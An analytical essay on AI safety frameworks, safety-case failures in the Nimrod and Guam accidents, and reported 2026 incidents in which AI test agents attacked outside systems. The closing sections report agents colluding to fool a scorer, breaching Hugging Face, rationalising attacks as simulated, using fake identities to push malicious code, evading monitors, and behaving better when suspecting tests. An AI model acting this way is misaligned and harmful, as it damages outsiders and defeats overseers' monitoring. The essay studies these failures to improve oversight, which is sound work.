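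A serious argument for weaker consequences is that staff can be more candid if crossing a threshold leads only to a report. But the finding may then change little. Under Anthropic's current policy, crossing the research threshold obliges the company to obtain an outside review if it has significantly redacted its risk report, but does not by itself require it to stop.

### What counts as twice as fast

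The research threshold shows how much a small change in wording can matter. Anthropic first described it as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers asked whether that meant doubling the rate of progress or only the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the rate means they improve by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less improvement, because progress also depends on computing power.

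The July revision also addressed whether AI would cross the threshold by only making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose models gained 10 points a year on some scale before AI contributed much to research. Progress from other sources then slows, so that models would gain only 5 points a year without AI's help, but AI brings the total back to 10. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been, yet models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that such a doubling would not cross the threshold, because progress might continue at the same pace instead of accelerating.

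That reason fits the threshold's purpose, and the revised rule is easier to check. An outsider with enough data can measure how fast models improved, but can only estimate how fast they would have improved without AI. The rule is also narrower, because a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

METR later thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold even under the July wording. If Anthropic meant the change to keep its models below the threshold, it did little to achieve that.

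To Mowshowitz, the new research wording seems acceptable, but the revised weapons threshold is too narrow because it covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. Mowshowitz expects a leading company to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model stays below it but is obviously dangerous. On this view, the companies' judgement matters more than their written rules. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about which models to release, but wants them to make some real sacrifices to honour a threshold even when they have come to think it foolish.

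### Telling learning from retreat

The date of a revision is useful but ambiguous evidence of why a company made it. A company that wanted to escape a rule would change it just before the rule applied. But staff who wanted to improve a threshold might also revise it late, because they learn most about what it means when a model comes close to it. A change is therefore more reassuring if the company made it before it had test results for the next model. The publication date alone can't show that the change came first, since staff may already have seen early results.

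The reason should also be testable. Anthropic said in 2024 that testing less often would lead to better tests. Outsiders could check whether the later tests drew out more of the models' abilities. This was a fair thing to check because Anthropic had admitted that some earlier tests lacked basic techniques for doing so.

Anthropic's main reason for the February 2026 change was that the world might become less safe if it alone applied the old safeguards. It did not argue that the safeguards were unnecessary. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones press ahead, had not yet arisen. The argument may be right, as GovAI partly accepts, but it rests on a prediction about competitors, not on new evidence that the models were less dangerous. In that sense the change was a retreat from a safety commitment, even if it was justified.

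The most informative check would be to apply the old and new rules to the same model. If both led to the same decision, the revision would not have affected it. If the old rule required a delay and the new one didn't, the company would have to explain why the model was safe enough to proceed. Anthropic could have done this in August by assessing its models under both the May and July wordings. This would have added little work, since staff had already gathered most of the evidence.

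Outsiders can make the same comparison for promises that aren't part of a framework. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under a later accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's promise, so a reader who saw only its announcement would not know that it had promised more. The agreements may still lead to fuller access later.

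Reinterpreting a rule is harder to detect than rewriting it, because it leaves no entry in a changelog. A company can make reinterpretation easier to detect by publishing a numerical threshold early. For its August report, Anthropic tested whether models could find the causes of past problems in its own research. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 percent, and the company suggested that a score of about 85 percent would mean a model could replace its research staff, according to Mowshowitz. The test may be a poor measure of that ability, but Anthropic published the threshold while its best model was still well below it. If a later model passes 85 percent, outsiders can see whether the company acts on the result or changes the test.

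## Learning from accidents in systems that had been declared safe

A company can keep to its own thresholds and still approve a system that goes on to kill people. The accident reveals that a serious hazard was present and that the people who wrote, checked and signed the safety case did not stop it. Investigators can then use retrospective analysis, working back through the safety case to find where the process failed. This resembles a test with a planted hazard, except that nobody planted the hazard and the harm was real.

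### From the accident back to the argument

Investigators begin with the safety case as it stood before the accident, so an AI company that revises its risk reports should keep every dated version.

The investigators then look for the claim that the accident refuted. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is usually too vague to refute, and one accident may not refute even a precise claim about risk. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one crash per million flying hours, and an aircraft crashes when the fleet has flown 400,000 hours. Even if the estimate was right, the chance of at least one crash by then was 33 percent (1 − e^−0.4). Investigators therefore work down from the top claim to specific ones that somebody could have checked, such as that a compartment has a fire extinguisher.

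Four questions help to find what went wrong. Had the organisation listed the hazard? If so, was the evidence about it correct? If it was, did it support the conclusion that the system was safe? If somebody noticed the problem, did anyone with the power to fix it do so? Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. An organisation that overlooked a hazard may need to consult people with different experience, but a longer list of hazards won't help one that ignored a warning.

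Finally, the investigators propose a change to the process and ask whether it would have caught the problem using only information available at the time. They should also ask how many harmless systems the change would have delayed.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had a completed safety case for the Nimrod. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the loss, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The inquiry had no statutory powers and worked in ministry premises with some ministry staff, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought its conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about its independence.

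The most likely physical cause of the accident, according to the executive summary reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, was that fuel overflowed during refuelling and got into a compartment beside a fuel tank, where a hot-air duct ignited it. The aircraft's makers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

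Most of the wreckage disappeared, so some doubt remains about where the fuel came from. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and the safety case was wrong about the duct wherever the fuel came from.

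Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and the ministry team that supported the Nimrod carried out the third. BAE Systems handed over its part in 2004 with 40 percent of the hazards still "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". According to Haddon-Cave, the company deliberately did not disclose how much it had left unfinished, and the ministry team did not read the reports carefully enough to find out. The team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

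The ministry also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. An inspector who checked only for an independent signature would have missed these failures.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. This helps explain the errors in the table, most of which are listed in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

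| Claim or entry in the safety case | What was true | Where the process failed |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and suppress a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such equipment | Wrong evidence |
| Crews used the duct only when starting the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight | Wrong evidence |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places | Conclusion drawn from the design, not the ageing aircraft |
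| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 | Estimate contradicted by service records |
| No entry for fuel re-entering the fuselage after an overflow | Earlier flights had shown that this could happen | Hazard missing from the list |
| H73, the fire risk from the duct: "Open", later "Tolerable" | The risk was catastrophic | Finding not acted on |

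The estimate for fuel leaks was badly wrong. At the estimated rate of one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. The error would be smaller if the rate applied to each coupling separately, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls the estimate far too optimistic.

### Why everyone thought the aircraft was safe

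Haddon-Cave concluded that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the whole safety case. The aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork.

The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the risk had not stayed constant. The aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989, so the record before then was not evidence that the equipment was safe. The RAF also used its Nimrods more heavily from the late 1990s, as they were getting older and harder to maintain. And the record included warnings. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had become so familiar that they no longer caused alarm, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

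### Which change would have caught the hazard

A rule against signing off a safety case with open hazards would have stopped the handover in 2004, but it might not have saved the aircraft. The ministry team eventually dealt with H73 by giving it the wrong label, and a stricter deadline for closing hazards might have led staff to mislabel more of them.

Involving aircrew and maintenance staff would probably have worked better. They knew before the accident when crews used the duct and how often fuel leaked, so they could have corrected the claims about both. Somebody could also have inspected the compartment for dangerous combinations of equipment. *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) describes a method for finding hazards that arise because one system is too close to another. An inspector using it would have had good reason to ask about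 a hot duct in a place that fuel could reach. Either change could also have revealed the missing fire equipment.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted the cases to be shorter and to be called "Risk Cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Anthropic gave a similar reason for calling its 2025 pilot document a risk report. The inquiry's other main recommendation was an independent airworthiness authority. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told MPs how the government was creating one, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

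The new Military Aviation Authority did not adopt every recommendation. Its manual still calls the document a safety case and defines it as an argument that an aircraft "is safe", close to the wording Haddon-Cave had wanted to replace. The authority's audits later found that people understood safety cases poorly, and that many were collections of evidence with no argument connecting it. It commissioned research into the problem, which reported in 2016. Creating a new regulator had not fixed the practice within several years, although its audits found the weakness without another crash.

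### An altitude warning switched off at Guam

Official accident investigators usually try to explain the accident, which is slightly different from finding flaws in the argument that the system was safe. *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (Greenwell, Strunk and Knight, 2004) argues that investigators therefore miss some of the lessons. The paper treats a safety case as still developing while the system is in use. A failure can reveal a flaw in the safety argument, and the paper says analysts should use that argument to decide what to learn and what to recommend. Its example is the failure history of an air-traffic-control safety system.

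*What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, by Greenwell and Knight, examines the history of a system that warns air traffic controllers when an aircraft is flying too low. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Investigators blamed the crash mainly on the pilots, but found that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had deliberately switched off most of the warning system.

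The system covered a circle around the Guam radar with a radius of 55 nautical miles. Controllers had been getting too many false alarms, so managers set the software to ignore aircraft within 54 nautical miles, a change they intended to be temporary. This left a ring one mile wide, about 3.6 percent of the original area (1 − 54²/55²). A later simulation found that the full system would have warned controllers 64 seconds before the crash, which investigators thought was enough time to prevent it.

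The hazard had been identified, since the warning system existed to stop aircraft from flying into the ground. The mistake was to infer that the system would give a warning because it had been installed. An FAA inspector recorded the setting in July 1995 but classed it as "informational" and recommended no action. Another inspection three months before the crash missed it.

The official investigators listed the disabled system as a contributing cause but made no recommendation about it. Greenwell and Knight conclude that the problem went beyond Guam, because the FAA let staff at 193 sites change the software without asking how each change affected the overall case for safety. They recommend a safety analysis before anyone changes such software. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that loosens a misuse filter because users complain about false alarms. *A Systematic Approach to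 Safety Case Maintenance* describes a way to trace how a change affects the rest of an argument, which gets harder as safety cases grow.

False alarms may also have weakened a second protection at Guam. Cockpit equipment called out the aircraft's altitude, but the crew largely ignored it, possibly because such equipment was known for nuisance messages there. If so, the two protections were less independent than they looked. Suppose each fails one time in ten. They would fail together one time in a hundred if they were independent, but as often as one time in ten if false alarms disabled both.

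### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem with safety cases goes deeper than careless work. Habli and colleagues discuss a 2011 critique in which she suggested that safety cases may do harm even if cost doesn't matter. One concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and explain away the rest. A person whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a reason to do both.

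For example, the Nimrod's safety case included protective equipment that did not exist. Haddon-Cave had similarly criticized military safety cases in general as self-fulfilling prophecies, in which writers argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

Leveson also objects to analysing accidents as chains of broken parts, and in the lecture *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* proposes shifting from making components more reliable to controlling how the whole system behaves. According to the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that no part of XV230 failed. The relief valve released fuel and the duct carried hot air, as their designers intended, and the combination was deadly. An engineer who checked each part separately could have approved them all.

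Leveson's method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), comes from the approach in *Engineering a Safer World*. Investigators first identify the hazard and the rules that should have controlled it, for example that fuel must never reach a hot surface. They then map every person and organisation responsible for enforcing those rules, from designers and mechanics to managers and regulators, and ask what each one did, what they knew, and why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time. Investigators also look at how the parts of the system communicated and how controls weakened over the years, and then recommend changes to the system as a whole.

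A CAST analysis of the Nimrod accident would look beyond the false claims in the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without adequate supervision. The ministry was reorganising at the time, and its logistics branch had a target of cutting costs by 20 percent in five years. Correcting the safety case would not have removed those pressures, which could have affected the next safety case too. Haddon-Cave investigated many of these causes but also singled out ten people for significant criticism. CAST puts less weight on blame, because an investigator who stops at a person's mistake may never ask what made it likely.

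### The defenders' reply

People who favour safety cases accept much of this. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed a leading notation for safety cases, had already asked in a January 2008 article whether they were working. The article, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises, describes seven traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after finishing the design, when problems are too expensive to fix and they can only excuse them. Another is a shortage of people with the skill to challenge the argument. Kelly recommended starting the safety case early, keeping it in use, and making sure somebody competent challenges it.

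Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, likewise treats confirmation bias as a central problem for anyone judging a safety case, but also explains why engineers might still want one. Older standards mostly tell them to repeat practices that grew out of past accidents, which works less well for a new kind of system that fails in new ways. If engineers have to write down why their evidence is sufficient, other people can at least find the weak step.

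Habli and colleagues reject criticisms that assume engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the worry about confirmation bias credible. Sujan and colleagues suggest that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. That would reduce the pressure to reach a favourable conclusion.

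The Nimrod accident offers evidence for both sides. The design flaws and the belief that the aircraft was safe existed before the safety case, so abolishing safety cases would not have removed either. Because the false claims were in writing, investigators could later compare each one with the aircraft. But a reader who believed the claim about fire equipment would have had less reason to worry about a fire. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly.

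That condition makes the defence hard to test, because no accident can count against the method if defenders blame every one on a badly written safety case. In 2025, nearly two decades after Kelly's warning, Hawkins described the standard of practice as mixed. If the method works only when experts use it, it should be judged partly by how often they do. Defenders could make their claim testable by saying in advance what a proper safety case requires, then measuring how many cases meet that standard and whether those cases uncover more hazards.

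### Hindsight and the accidents that never happened

Anyone who studies the Nimrod accident today knows that H73 was the fatal hazard, so they may see the fire as more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. If BAE Systems numbered its hazards in sequence, there were at least 73, and about 29 or more were open. The label "Open" didn't distinguish the fatal hazard from the others. This weakens any criticism that staff should have foreseen the fire. They can still be criticized for signing off, because so much unfinished work was a reason to wait even if they couldn't tell which hazard would kill people.

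Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss is plausible but harder to assess, because nobody can rerun the years from 2001 to 2006 with a better safety case. A study could reduce hindsight bias by giving reviewers several old safety cases, some for systems that later had accidents and some for systems that didn't, without revealing which were which. If reviewers could pick out the ones that preceded accidents, the warning signs were visible beforehand. The study would have to use obscure accidents, since many safety engineers would recognise the Nimrod.

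Studying accidents also can't show how often safety cases succeed. Suppose 100 aircraft designs each have a fatal flaw that will cause a crash unless the safety case catches it. If safety cases catch 90 of the flaws, 10 designs crash, and if they catch 50, 50 designs crash. Either way, investigators who study only the crashes will find that the safety case failed every time. They can learn a lot about how safety cases fail, but not what share of flaws they catch. Accidents differ, so lessons from a handful may not apply to the next system.

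Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents and also show which protections worked. On 28 June 1999, a British Airways jumbo jet with 419 people on board passed within 600 feet of a Korean cargo plane over China. Greenwell and Knight attribute the near miss to a failure of the onboard collision-avoidance system. Investigators could examine the failure with both aircraft intact and both crews alive. But learning from near misses depends on people reporting them, and an organisation that encourages reports may look more dangerous than one that discourages them. A near miss also doesn't show whether the final protection held because of good design or luck. *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis* raises the same problem about the absence of accidents in general.

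Investigators can learn more by comparing a system that had an accident with similar systems that didn't. Haddon-Cave criticised the ministry for outsourcing the Nimrod safety case, but also found that it routinely outsourced other safety cases. Outsourcing alone therefore can't explain why this aircraft crashed when others didn't, although it may have made all of them less safe.

After the Guam crash, the FAA gathered some of the data needed to compare Guam with sites that hadn't had a crash. It checked 192 other warning systems and found only two with the wrong settings, while a review of ten control towers found that most controllers knew little about the system. Controllers' poor knowledge was common at sites without a crash, so it explains less about Guam than the switched-off warning, which was rare. But the FAA probably undercounted the bad settings. When it sent aircraft to test 23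 sites, it found another zone where the software ignored low-flying aircraft. And in January 1998, after the FAA had announced its reforms, a small jet crashed near Houston, where the warning software had a minimum altitude of 100 feet instead of 402. Either the FAA's checks had missed that error or somebody had introduced it since.

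## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about company frameworks

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked outsiders during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Claude models entered real companies' systems in four incidents during Anthropic's tests. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an Anthropic model called Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but each involved a real hazard and left dated records of what staff saw and did.

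The questions investigators asked about the Nimrod also apply to these incidents. Did the company's framework include the hazard? Did it cover testing as well as release? Who noticed the problem, how long did that take, and what changed?

All three cases happened during cybersecurity tests, which companies run partly because their frameworks require them to measure dangerous abilities. To find out what a model can do, testers switch off the filters that normally block attacks and ask the model to break into a practice target. If a framework adds protections only at release, the model therefore has the fewest protections during these tests, when people are asking it to carry out attacks.

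### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

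Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents also entered OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

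OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
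| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken control of an internal service | Staff repaired the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and connected them to the breach on 20 July |

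Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI realized this nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents communicating without permission. OpenAI's security tools had raised alerts, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected the warnings in time.

OpenAI says it also had a tool for monitoring agents' written reasoning that could have caught the attack. It used the tool on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after learning what the agents had done. A fair assessment would also count the harmless runs the monitor would have interrupted.

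There is better evidence that stopping the run on 27 June would have helped, because responders already knew that agents were misusing an internal service. Stopping would have delayed a test but given staff time to find out how the agents were communicating. It might not have prevented the July attack, since staff paused on 5 July and still missed the wider problem.

OpenAI's framework listed cybersecurity as a risk. But during the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company said it meant to require safeguards against misalignment only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Five months later, its agents kept up an attack for days without human direction.

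OpenAI had built its strongest protections around release. Customers' models ran with instructions, filters and automatic checks that the test agents lacked. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A review triggered by release would not have covered the main research model.

METR's investigation independently supports much of the account of what the agents did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and these agents were often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The explanation of why staff did not act sooner therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's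 own account.

OpenAI paused some of its work, shut down the research model and stopped training models derived from it. It now requires reasoning monitors on all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

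### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open.

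A fourth incident came to light in August. While collecting transcripts for METR, staff found some that the first search had missed. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging but still compatible with a search that misses up to 53 percent of such incidents, by the calculation used earlier for planted saboteurs. The miss rate could be higher for unfamiliar kinds of incident, because staff already knew about these four when they broadened the search.

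The incidents involved four models and seven test runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the transcript. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

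Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards whatever allowed it to continue. Researchers had edited Mythos 5's transcript to make the real internet easier to recognise, and the model still usually went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

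The new diagnosis means the company has to fix the model as well as close the open connection. A model that explains away evidence of harm could cause trouble in any setting where another protection fails.

Anthropic had described the hazard only in general terms. Its 2025 pilot report listed nine routes to catastrophe, but none described a model attacking an unrelated company to finish an exercise. The list covered only catastrophes, so that omission doesn't by itself show poor analysis. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. But the company had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

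Anthropic's August risk report covers isolation and monitoring during training, evaluations and release. But when the company tested one of the report's monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. It flagged so few because the model had written that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Readers would not have learned of this weakness from a report that said only that monitoring was in place.

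Anthropic also had a faint warning sign while training Mythos 5. It trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for respecting boundaries, including accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

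The tests were too imprecise to show whether a small drop in the score mattered. Delaying a release after every small drop to wait for clearer evidence would have been burdensome, but Anthropic could have repeated the comparison with harder scenarios. When it later compared versions trained from the same starting point, the version given more alignment exercises showed significantly less biased reasoning.

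Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents, along with monitors that halt a run if a model probes its isolated environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without cybersecurity filters. It would also help for an engineer to check from inside each environment that the internet is unavailable. This check doesn't require understanding a model's motives, and it could have exposed the faulty connection behind all four incidents.

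METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to confidential information and Anthropic's employees. The agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, was initially for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Until it does, outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of the causes.

### The AI Security Institute's test

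The third set of events took place at a government institute rather than a company. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst of these cases, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

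Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its runs, but that figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents reused accounts and files left by an earlier one. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

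AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so an agent could act for up to three days before anyone intervened. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before these actions began.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In its own tests, Anthropic relied on the environment being cut off from the internet. Each organisation depended on a protection that failed or was missing in the other's tests.

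A later experiment suggests that an explicit instruction might have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted its malicious change. They added 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

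An instruction would therefore probably have prevented most but not all attacks. The researchers put the instruction in the model's summary of its earlier work, and it might have been more effective in the tester's original instructions. But an outsider's safety should not depend on an instruction that a model fails to follow even 12 percent of the time, so AISI would still need to restrict what its agents can reach.

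AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks have a permitted solution. Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and did not send AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A pause can prevent another accident while testers improve their security, but it also removes an independent check on a new model, so part of the repair weakened the framework.

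### Why later models behaved better

Anthropic and AISI both found that some later Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic emphasises better training as the reason, while AISI suspects that newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

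Anthropic's best evidence comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that it trained from the same starting point. It scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the version with more alignment exercises. Because the two versions shared a starting point, the difference between them is good evidence that training affected the score. But all the scores came from simulations, so the exercises could also have made the model better at recognising tests.

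Järviniemi and colleagues did not see Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, attack in their replay. Its reasoning showed more signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, and they think this may partly explain the improvement, because such suspicions generally led models not to attack.

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a model attacks in half of the runs where it does not suspect an alignment test and in none of the runs where it does. If it suspects a test in 20 percent of runs, testers will see attacks in 40 percent. If a later model with the same attack rates suspects a test in 70 percent of runs, testers will see attacks in only 15 percent, even though it is just as dangerous when it does not suspect a test.

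In Anthropic's simulations, models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that the surroundings or the people in them were not real. A model may therefore attack more if it thinks its target is fake, even though it may attack less if it thinks somebody is judging its conduct. Testers who record only whether a model mentions a simulation could mix up these two effects and learn little about either.

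Researchers could limit the comparison to runs where neither suspicion appears in the written reasoning. That would help, although a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Records of long tasks in ordinary use would be more convincing, if someone checked them for harmful actions rather than just counting complaints.

### What companies and METR had expected

Anthropic's published ratings had given little warning of these events. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In the simulation Anthropic built after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke bad behaviour, so neither figure estimates how often the models behave this way in ordinary use. But the gap shows that the earlier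 assessment missed an important difference between the two models.

Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during pre-release testing, so Anthropic probably already had the transcript when it published the rating. The test was meant to measure cybersecurity ability, and nobody had noticed what it revealed about the model's alignment. A company could reduce this problem by checking every test for harmful conduct, whatever it is meant to measure.

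In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR drew some confidence from the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then about the January incident, in which an early version of the model had broken into outside systems. The break-in doesn't refute their low estimate of the risk, because it was far from a catastrophe and involved an unfinished model, but it does show that an absence of known incidents may be partly due to how little anyone has looked for them.

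Anthropic acknowledged the new evidence in August by raising its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", but it gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much more danger the company now sees.

METR's spring forecast was more accurate. METR had predicted that agents inside the companies could start a small rogue deployment but not keep a large one going. The motive in the Hugging Face attack also closely matched the one METR had described, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power.

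The incident matches a rogue deployment less closely. OpenAI's staff had started the agents and knew they were running, but did not know that hundreds of them were working together on an attack. About 700 agents may also be more than METR meant by a small deployment. Once OpenAI's responders understood the problem, they quickly began stopping the tests, as METR would have expected. The incident did not test whether agents could resist being shut down, because they were trying to pass ExploitGym.

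OpenAI had taken part in METR's assessment, but its reasoning monitors still did not cover these tests almost four months after the assessment ended. The forecast was accurate enough to justify wider monitoring, but OpenAI did not make that change in time.

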